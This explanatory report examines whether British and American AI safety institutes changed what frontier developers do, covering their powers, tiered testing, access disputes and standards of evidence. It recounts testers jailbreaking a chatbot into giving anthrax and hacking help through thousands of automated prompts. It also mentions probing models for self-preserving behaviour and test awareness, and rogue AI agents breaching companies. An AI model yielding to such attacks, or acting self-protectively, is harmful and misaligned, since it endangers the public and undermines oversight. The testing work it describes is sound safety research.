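# Did government AI safety institutes change what frontier AI developers do? The claims, the criticisms and the evidence, 2023 to 2026

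## What the institutes are and what is claimed for and against them

A government AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, normally without power to license or ban them. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) lists others in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, but almost all the public evidence concerns the British and American institutes. Both test models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them.

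Those companies are the frontier developers, the few firms (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that build the most capable general-purpose models. The argument about the institutes is mostly about these firms' conduct, meaning what they do about safety. Conduct includes a developer's testing and its safeguards, which are measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests, such as filters and refusal training (teaching the model to decline). It also includes the release decision, which covers whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards the firm makes a model available, and the firm's frontier safety policy, the published rules that link dangerous capabilities to the protections they require.

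The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* uses the latest name.

### Why governments founded them

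The British institute goes back to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute on 26 October 2023, as Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. Its first staff came from the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers had announced that April. The taskforce became the institute on 2 November, the second day of the AI safety summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park.

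Ministers gave their reasons for creating the institute in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. Tests that touch on national security require secret knowledge that only states hold. Ministers also doubted that they could regulate a technology well without understanding it.

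The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It had three jobs: to test advanced systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. It was given the third job because competition law and trade secrets limit what rival firms can tell one another, and a trusted intermediary could pass on some of that information.

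Government testing had wider backing at Bletchley. Ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI took part in the session on it, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). According to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, they foresaw government agencies testing new models before and after release.

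The Department of Commerce (2023) placed the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute was to carry out duties that President Biden had given the department in an executive order earlier that week. Its tasks reflected NIST's role. Besides evaluating the most advanced models, its staff were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for outside researchers.

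The Trump administration rewrote that list in June 2025, when it renamed the institute CAISI. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI was to be industry's main contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

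### What powers they have

Neither institute can stop a release. The British government said in the founding paper that its institute was "not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions, and that its tests were not meant to designate any system as safe. A year later Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, repeated in *Our First Year* that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the companies remained responsible for their models. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Office enforces the AI Act, under which the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw the model.

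The American institute has no stronger powers. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a summer 2026 article in Transformer, no statute sets out its tasks, and nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to it. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies, the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The framework is also voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

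The institutes can affect a developer's conduct only through what their testers find and whom they tell. A developer may act on a finding because it is useful, or because ignoring it could be awkward if ministers later decide to legislate.

### How a test runs

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from the institute's first year, is the most detailed public description of how an institute tests models. Staff first choose a model that is likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using the computing power that went into training it as a rough guide. The developer then gives them access. Testing by an outside body before a model is released is called pre-deployment testing. The institute also tests models already on the market, partly to have a baseline for judging the next one.

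What the testers measure falls under a few headings:

- *Cyber.* A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model, equipped with software tools, has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. A program can score the result automatically. A harder exercise is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which The New York Times reported would usually take a skilled human 20 hours.
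- *Chemistry and biology.* Testers check whether the model can instruct, troubleshoot and coach a person through dangerous work.
- *Autonomy.* They check whether the model can carry out long sequences of actions by itself, in ways that might limit human oversight.
- *Safeguards.* They check how much effort it takes to get past the developer's protections.

The institute also studies effects on society, such as how far a chatbot can shift people's beliefs.

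DualChem, a recent American benchmark that the company Scale AI built with CAISSI, gives an idea of the chemistry questions. The answers to its 600 questions could help either a legitimate chemist or someone who wants to cause harm. FedScoop reported that Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it and that the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

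Testers have little time before a launch, so the British institute sorted its work into three tiers. In the lightest, which is automated, the model answers large sets of questions and a second language model grades the answers against rubrics written by experts. This takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the scores suggest a worrying gain over earlier models, staff spend one to two weeks on manual work, which includes tailored prompting, new attack strategies and some expert red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The most intensive tier follows a large jump in capability or a worrying result from the manual work, and it can last several weeks. It may include an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the AI system and with existing tools such as internet search.

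The scheme was a pilot, and the institute described it as an ideal it had not yet reached. Its staff did not know how well the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones. This matters because if the automatic tier misses a danger, nothing triggers the tiers that might have caught it.

A related problem is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers rewrite prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, give it tools and try to break its safeguards. They admitted that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that these testers did not get the dangerous behaviour out of the model in the time they had.

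The testers then report their results to the developer. The New York Times described one session in London in May 2026, in which four experts tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot that the paper agreed not to name. The chatbot refused at first, but complied after the testers used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. (A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests.) Xander Davies, who leads the team, said of the companies: "They try to fix it, report something back to us."

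The institute keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it publishes only selected results, with sensitive and proprietary material removed, as the industry body techUK (2024) explained. Some findings appear in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

### Staff and money

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Its predecessor, the taskforce, started with £100 million in 2023, and the government's Spending Review of June 2025 set aside £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The £360 million that The New York Times reported in May 2026 must be a total over several years.

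Congress provided $10 million to set up the American institute in the fiscal 2024 budget, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. The regular appropriation was still $10 million in 2026. Published comparisons with the British institute's funding differ because of a loan. CAISI, the American institute, received $10 million from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer counted half of it, which brings the American total to $15 million, and reported that the British institute had almost six times the American funding. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British. The British budget of £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, so both ratios are roughly right. Transformer also reported that the British institute had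 more than three times as many staff, which would leave the American one with a few dozen people.

The developers operate on a much larger financial scale. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic, worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, could soon be worth $900 billion. The British institute's entire multi-year funding is about one two-thousandth of that sum, though a valuation doesn't measure a company's budget or its spending on safety. Pay is a more direct comparison. Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

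### Four claims and their opposites

Most of the critics want stronger institutes, and hardly anyone quoted below would abolish them. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI asked American policymakers in 2026 to give CAISI more money and support. The disagreement is over what the institutes have achieved so far, which depends on what developers would have done without them.

Supporters claim that testing made models safer. Narayan (2026), the British AI minister, told Parliament on 27 March 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute had identified many vulnerabilities, which labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. He had made a similar claim in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's press release for the institute's first report on trends in AI. Davies, speaking from inside the institute,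 said the companies "actually strengthen their system with us". *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, a commentary by Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) for Tech Policy Press, credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

Critics say that outsiders have to take the fixes on trust. Narayan did not say how many vulnerabilities there were or who checked the repairs, and much of the institute's research goes only to certain government agencies and companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, complained to the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety testing in the United States "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye" but are not. This is especially awkward for the British government, which founded its institute partly because nobody could verify the companies' own tests.

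The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds made a blunter objection in the Commons on 20 May 2026. She said the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images (quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Her example is as much a criticism of the institute's scope as of its skill, because the test areas it listed in its first year did not include image generation.

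The claim about releases is modest. The AI Security Institute says its close work with companies enables it to "support their safety-related decisions", which stops short of claiming to have changed one. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute had access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release, and that this served to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Neither statement includes an example of a launch that went differently as a result.

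Critics reply that no institute has delayed a launch. Transformer argued something close to this about CAISI. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but CAISI was only "peripherally involved" in those decisions, and its evaluations seem to have had little influence on them. A defender could answer that release decisions were never the institutes' job, and the British institute's founding paper supports this. But anybody who gives that answer can no longer count influence over releases among the institutes' achievements.

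Supporters have stronger evidence for the institutes' expertise. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) called the British institute the world's leading government capability in AI safety and security research. It counted more than 30 advanced models tested, compared with the 16 that Ilott and Leung reported after one year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praised the institute for bringing technical talent into government at less than private-sector pay. Transformer, in an article about CAISI's weakness, still reported that the center's technical staff are widely rated among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

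Doubters ask whether the institutes' staff can keep up. The British institute's researchers "do not receive information about how top AI models are trained and created", The New York Times reported, but the institute claims on its website to have "privileged access to their development approaches". These statements are hard to reconcile unless the access covers safety methods but not training. In the United States, Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, told Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. An agent can book the right flight, he said, but make a huge mistake along the way that a check of the final result would miss. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology is moving compared with the institutions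 that have to respond.

It is also uncertain whether the institutes will last in the form their founders intended. In 2023 British ministers described theirs as "established for the long-term" and promised yearly funding for the rest of the decade, as long as it could show it still needed the money. A year later Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to give it a statutory footing, which they called critical to its power and independence. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote, it still had no legal power to compel companies to share models and depended on the companies' goodwill. That July, Computer Weekly had reported that a new government under Andy Burnham had announced plans to drop the institute's parent department.

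The American institute is the critics' main example. In November 2026 it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to Associated Press. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would fill such posts. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testing is for if the administration also encourages the largest companies to set up their own evaluations or hire outside evaluators. Others told Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more funding.

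The US government has also disrupted the British institute's work. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who call the institute "highly effective", concluded that it could no longer take that access for granted.

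## What would show that an institute changed a developer's conduct

A minister who says that developers fixed what an institute found and a critic who says that no institute has delayed a launch can both be right, because a developer can repair a model without delaying its launch. Before weighing the record, it helps to separate the changes an institute could bring about and decide how much proof a claim about each one needs.

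### Four kinds of change

The most direct change is to a safeguard. A developer might retrain the model to refuse a type of request, or add or tighten a filter. The AI Security Institute described how testers could tell the developer about a particular attack, or about an area where the model goes along with plainly harmful requests, so that the developer can strengthen its protections there. Such a fix may stop the reported attack but leave a slightly different one open. It also may not last, because it applies to one version of the model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders early access to check again.

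A developer can also release a model later than planned, to fewer customers, or with some of its abilities switched off. A delay is hard for outsiders to confirm because usually only the company knows the date it had planned.

A developer may adopt a new practice for every model, such as letting outside testers work on a version without refusal training. This matters more than a patch because it also covers models the institute never sees. It is harder to trace to an institute, though, because practices also spread between companies through published papers and staff who change jobs.

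Finally, a developer can write down a commitment, in its frontier safety policy or in an agreement with a government. The text is often public, so this is the easiest change to observe and probably the easiest to overrate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three developers' policies on outside evaluation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A company could keep any of these promises without inviting outside testers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded another written commitment, to publish key evaluation materials and ask experts for input, which did not require anyone outside to replicate the results. A written promise is weak evidence of changed conduct until the company does something that the promise requires and that it did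 not do before.

Conduct can also change for the worse. A company might cut back its own testing because a government team now does some of it.

### A scale of evidence

Other public bodies also have to show results without the power to compel change. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress and cannot order them to act, but GAO (2014) reported results for the taxpayer because agencies take its recommendations. GAO guidance lets staff count a financial benefit only if the agency or Congress has completed or substantially completed the action, generally within the past two fiscal years, and staff can show a cause-and-effect relationship between GAO's work and the action.

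The same demands, applied to AI testing, give a scale of five steps:

1. The institute tested the model.
2. It found something that the developer could act on.
3. The developer says that it acted.
4. An outsider confirmed the change.
5. There is reason to think that the developer would not have acted anyway.

Testing gives a developer an opportunity to change its conduct but does not show that it did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, by signing memoranda that gave the American institute access to their models. The point does not show whether that access changed either company's conduct. The research partnership with Google DeepMind that the AI Security Institute listed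 among its achievements for 2025 does not show a change in conduct either.

Official statements tend to combine the early steps. Narayan's claim about vulnerabilities, as printed in Computer Weekly, covers testing, finding and fixing together, and does not specify which developer fixed what.

To confirm a fix, somebody must test the released model and find the weakness gone. A retest by the institute is better evidence than the developer's word, but a third party's is better still, because the institute also gains from a success. The tester should try variations on the attack as well as the original, because the AI Security Institute does not want to reveal its full testing methods, even to developers, so a company may be repairing a weakness that it knows only in part. Brundage and colleagues write that the British and American institutes found problems that developers then fixed before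 release, but they cite earlier accounts for this, and repeating a claim doesn't confirm it. Confirming a delay requires proof of the original date, and confirming a new practice requires proof of when it began.

The last step is to establish the counterfactual, meaning what the developer would have done had the institute not existed. The retest in the fourth step can't show this, because it only tests whether the fix works. A company's internal messages could prove that it acted because of the institute even if nobody retested the fix.

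No one can rerun a launch without the institute to see whether the developer would have acted differently. Evaluators of a single case often use process tracing, in which they list the competing explanations, work out what evidence each would leave, and look for it. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group sees an advantage in using process tracing for work that does not lend itself to experiments, such as research, advocacy and policy dialogue. An institute's private report to a company is similar work.

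Some evidence can rule out an explanation but cannot confirm it. If the developer changed its filter before it received the institute's report, the report did not cause the change. A later change could have been caused by the report or by many other things. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising unless the explanation were true, such as a dated message ordering a fix because of the institute's findings. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, finding a smoking gun strongly supports an explanation but does not definitively rule out others, and failing to find one weakens the explanation but does not eliminate it. Evidence that confirms one explanation and excludes the rest is rarely available.

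### What else could explain the change

The most likely alternative explanation for a change is that the developer's own staff caused it. Developers run their own red teams and keep changing the model for many reasons in the weeks before launch. The institute may also be testing an earlier version than the one released. The AI Security Institute considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the final one. If a weakness appears in the early version but not in the released one, the institute's report may have prompted a fix, or further training may have unintentionally removed the weakness.

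Private evaluators also make it harder to credit an institute with a change. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares companies' safety practices, lists nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5, including the British and American institutes. At least four of the nine, including both institutes, tested safeguards against biological misuse, so an improvement in those safeguards could have several causes. Private evaluators sometimes test systems that the institutes do not. In March 2026 a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, Charnock and colleagues report. A government institute may still have contributed to a fix that follows a private evaluator's report, because the British institute gives away its testing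 software, Inspect, for others to use.

Competition can make a developer delay a launch because a rival has just released something better, but it can also push developers to relax their safety standards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how, when one lab weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. An institute that helped a company resist that pressure would have had a real effect, even though an observer would see no change.

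Developers also have financial reasons to fix a weakness, whoever found it. Brundage and colleagues argue that a company with good outside assessments can sell more easily to governments and regulated industries, and can use those assessments as evidence of reasonable care if someone sues. Some insurers refuse to cover AI-related harm, partly because they cannot measure the risk.

Governments also act through bodies other than the institutes. For example, the American government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026. New laws matter most for general practices and written commitments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, unless they have shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one or cannot find evaluators after reasonable effort. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire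 an independent auditor every year. A company that starts inviting outside testers after such rules appear may simply be complying with them.

Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that first signed the White House commitments, in July 2023, scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed that September scored about 45%. They suspect that the commitments already suited the early signers' businesses better. If so, a high score is weak evidence that signing changed a company's conduct. The same problem applies to the institutes, because developers gave them access voluntarily, and those most willing to do so may well be the ones that would have taken the most care anyway.

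A change in a developer's conduct can also have several causes. An institute may have brought forward a fix that would have come a month later, or supplied the detail that let the company's own team finish the fix. A claim that the institute contributed is legitimate as long as it specifies the contribution.

### Why the public record misleads in both directions

Developers and institutes both gain from announcing a success. The developer looks responsible, and the institute has something to show the ministers who set its budget. They have much less reason to announce that the institute reported a weakness and the developer released the model without fixing it. Suppose an institute reports ten weaknesses, the developer fixes four, and they publicise only the fixes. A reader of the public record would see four successes and no failures.

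Brundage and colleagues found that contracts between developers and outside testers are usually confidential, and that public reports rarely let a reader tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. The testers also depend on the companies' goodwill for access. The Future of Life Institute reports that GPT-5's outside testers worked under non-disclosure agreements before its release, that they needed OpenAI's approval to publish what they had found in that period, and that OpenAI had the final say over what went into the system card.

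Confidentiality hides successes too. A company that postpones a launch because of a dangerous flaw has strong reasons not to tell its rivals and customers. A developer may also not name its testers, as Google DeepMind did not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then outsiders cannot see whether an institute helped. The AI Security Institute gives each main AI company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name, and restricts information to staff who need it. These are sensible precautions, but they mean that few people even inside the institute could give a full account of a test.

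An institute could change a developer's conduct without finding any problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer that expects outside review may invest in stronger protections earlier. The institute would then find little wrong, and its result would look the same as that of a test too weak to find problems. The five-step scale misses this effect because its second step requires a finding.

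The more likely a change would have been to leak, the more the absence of reports counts as evidence that it did not happen. A two-month delay to a model that a company had already advertised would be hard to hide, so the absence of any such report is fairly good evidence that there was no delay. But the absence of reports about small repairs to filters is almost no evidence that none were made. Wang and colleagues were similarly careful with their scores. They gave a zero when they found no adequate public documentation, and stressed that the company might still have kept its promise.

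### An invented case

In this invented example, a developer called Larkfield plans to release a model on 1 June and gives an institute access on 4 May. Two weeks later the testers report a universal jailbreak that gets the model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Larkfield releases the model on 8 June with a new filter, and writes in the system card that it strengthened its safeguards after the institute's report. In July a university team tries the original jailbreak and twenty variations on the released model, and none works. A year later a lawsuit makes public a message from 19 May, in which Larkfield's head of product writes that the company had meant to launch with the old filters and will now add a new one because of the institute's report.

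This record passes all five steps. Leaving out one piece at a time shows what each contributes.

| Missing piece | What the rest still shows | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's test | Larkfield added a filter after some outside report | A private evaluator sent the report |
| The finding | The institute tested the model, and a new filter appeared | Larkfield had scheduled the filter months earlier |
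| Larkfield's statement | The early version had a weakness that the released one lacks | Further training removed it by accident |
| The university's check | Larkfield says that it fixed the problem | The filter blocks only the prompts in the report |
| The message | A real fix followed a real finding | Larkfield's red team had found the same weakness and was already repairing it |

Some rough numbers, also invented, show why the message matters so much. Assume the odds are even that the institute caused the new filter rather than Larkfield adding it anyway. The chance of a fix soon after the report is, say, 90% if the institute was the cause and 60% if it wasn't, because companies often fix things before launches. The fix therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which gives a 60% chance that the institute was responsible. The chance of the message surfacing is, say, 20% if the institute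 was the cause and 1% if it wasn't. That multiplies the odds by another 20, to 30 to 1, or a chance of about 97%.

Larkfield also launched a week late, which may have had a different cause. Suppose the lawsuit turns up an engineering log showing that the computers needed to run the model for customers were not ready until 7 June. Larkfield would then have missed its 1 June launch date even without the jailbreak, so the institute could take credit for the filter but not for the delay.

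## Whether the institutes could test models before release

Neither institute has legal powers, so it can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands the model over. Otherwise it can test the model only after release, too late to influence the launch. In the months after the Bletchley summit, most developers apparently did not hand their models over. By 2026 the leading developers did so regularly, until the White House got involved in the British institute's access that autumn.

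### The Bletchley promise

Britain was asking for early access to models before it had an institute. In June 2023 Sunak told London Tech Week that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would offer it to British researchers, the New Statesman (2023) reported. At Bletchley in November he made the firmer-sounding announcement that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had.

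The text that the UK government published that day is weaker. The companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and agreed that tests should happen both before and after release. The text contains no duty to hand over a model, no deadline and no definition of which models count. Governments accepted a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", which for most of these companies meant the United States. Any more specific promise the companies made to Sunak has not been published.

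Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability" in the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), which also included supportive comments from the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, praised the testing commitments but also warned, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), that governments risked entrenching a handful of private companies.

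By February 2024 the institute and the companies were arguing over what they had agreed. According to China Daily, unnamed people close to the companies told the Financial Times that the firms had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of the institute's tests, and urged the institute to work faster. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied on LinkedIn that the companies had agreed that governments should test their models before release. This was compatible with the companies' position, because a firm can accept a test without promising to act on the result.

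That spring Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the institute before release. According to a newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, only London-based Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had already released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model then publicly available.

In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), Hogarth wrote that his staff had tested "a frontier model", which he did not name, before its release and had seen "real engagement" from the companies. He did not list any developer as having refused.

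The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024, asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused access, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The MPs expressed "major concern" about access to future models but praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team, Research Professional News reported. Rowe describes refusal as a contravention of the Bletchley agreement. That is a fair reading of Sunak's speech, but a company could have refused without breaking any specific term of the published statement.

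### Signed agreements and joint tests

Access improved that summer. In June 2024 Anthropic said it had given the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that the institute had shared its results with its American counterpart. The UK government (2024) had announced in April that the two governments would share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models.

The American institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The memoranda gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint safety research. Like the Bletchley statement, they were voluntary, but each was between one agency and one company, so it was clearer who had agreed to what.

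The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published a report on Claude in November 2024 and one on o1 in December. Testers compared each model with earlier ones on biology, hacking and software development, and also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. Both reports came out after the models were released. They are good evidence that the developers handed over the models in time for testing, and are among the most detailed public accounts of a government test.

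The British institute's count of 16 models in its first year is weaker evidence of early access. It probably includes models that were already public, because the institute's April 2024 exercise used only public models. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reports that officials said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". The officials wanted to work with more companies and expected the promised legislation to make that easier.

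### What access meant in practice

How much testers can find depends on how long they have the model, which version they get and what the developer tells them about it.

Testers need two versions of a model. To measure what it can do, they need a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, with the filters switched off, because a refusal may otherwise hide a dangerous ability. To find out whether the safeguards work, they need the version that customers will get.

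The Future of Life Institute compared the access that developers gave outside testers in 2025, relying partly on the companies' own answers to a survey.

| Model | Longest continuous access for any outside tester | Most open version supplied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, at most 3 | Helpful-only, no filters |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, at most 5 | Filters off |
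| xAI's Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only, no filters |

These are the best terms any tester received, so the government institutes may have had worse ones. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4.

These periods are short for the British institute's three tiers of testing. If staff worked through the tiers one after another, the three weeks for GPT-5 would be enough for the automated and manual stages but not for a study of how much the model helps a novice. Anthropic gave the institute an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025 and released the model on 29 September. In that week the testers looked for signs of misalignment, such as self-preserving behaviour or awareness of being tested.

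Google capped how many prompts its testers could send, though the cap was higher than the one for ordinary customers. Such a cap could seriously limit the British team's testing, because its jailbreaking algorithm sends thousands of automated prompts.

Developers shared less about how they had built their models. For comparison, signatories to the European Union's code of practice are supposed to give outside evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), its chain of thought and relevant training data. The access in the table was through an interface where testers send prompts and get answers.

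*Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, argued that evaluators who don't know what is in the training data will struggle to judge whether a model has unforeseen or dangerous capabilities. Many evaluators told the think tank that current practices suit companies better than regulators or the public. The New York Times reported that British testers received no information about how top models are trained, which suggests that this was still a problem in 2026.

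At a hearing on 8 July 2026, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the MP Charlie Maynard said that the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He said it had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a compressed testing window. Narayan, the AI minister, disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models. He pointed to the companies' safety cards, offered the committee more detail and said that the institute got a first look "well before deployment".

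Neither man gave a number of days. Both accounts could be accurate, because testers can evaluate a model early without seeing the version that customers get.

### When a model counts as released

Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, but published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, only weeks later. In August, 60 British MPs and peers accused Google DeepMind, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers had signed around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Under the commitments, a company should explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models, but it does not have to invite any of them.

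The critics had a stronger point about timing. According to the Future of Life Institute, the most open access Google gave outsiders was to a version labelled "Preview 05-06" (6 May). By then the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks. Testing that version counts as pre-deployment testing only if "deployment" means the general release in June.

The dispute shows a loophole in promises to allow testing before release. A developer can call a public version experimental, let outsiders test a later one and truthfully say it kept its promise. To close the loophole, an institute would need the company to agree that a model counts as released once the public can use it.

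### Washington's agreements and the 30-day window

In May 2026 the American institute, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They covered joint research and testing before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Department of Commerce said it had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI now had agreements with five developers instead of two, but not with Meta, which had taken part at Bletchley.

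These agreements still let a company stop cooperating. The *AI Next Steps Letter* (14 May 2026) asks what policies the government would need if a company withheld its models "for financial or political reasons".

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a second route to early testing. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework, including a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give federal testers access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The developer does not have to wait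 the full 30 days or get approval to launch.

One earlier draft, never signed, would have made the process mandatory, and another set the window at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order rules out using it as authority for compulsory licensing, but it gives federal agencies a part in choosing which partners get early access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing the Department of Defense, which had labelled it a supply chain risk.

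Officials finished the framework in August and invited industry to a meeting about it, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was demanding publication, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The administration had let large companies preview the rules but had largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download.

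Thirty days is longer than OpenAI gave any outside tester of GPT-5. But companies often let trusted partners test a model shortly before launch. If the British institute counts as one of those partners, a full American review could leave British testers with much less time.

### The autumn 2026 dispute

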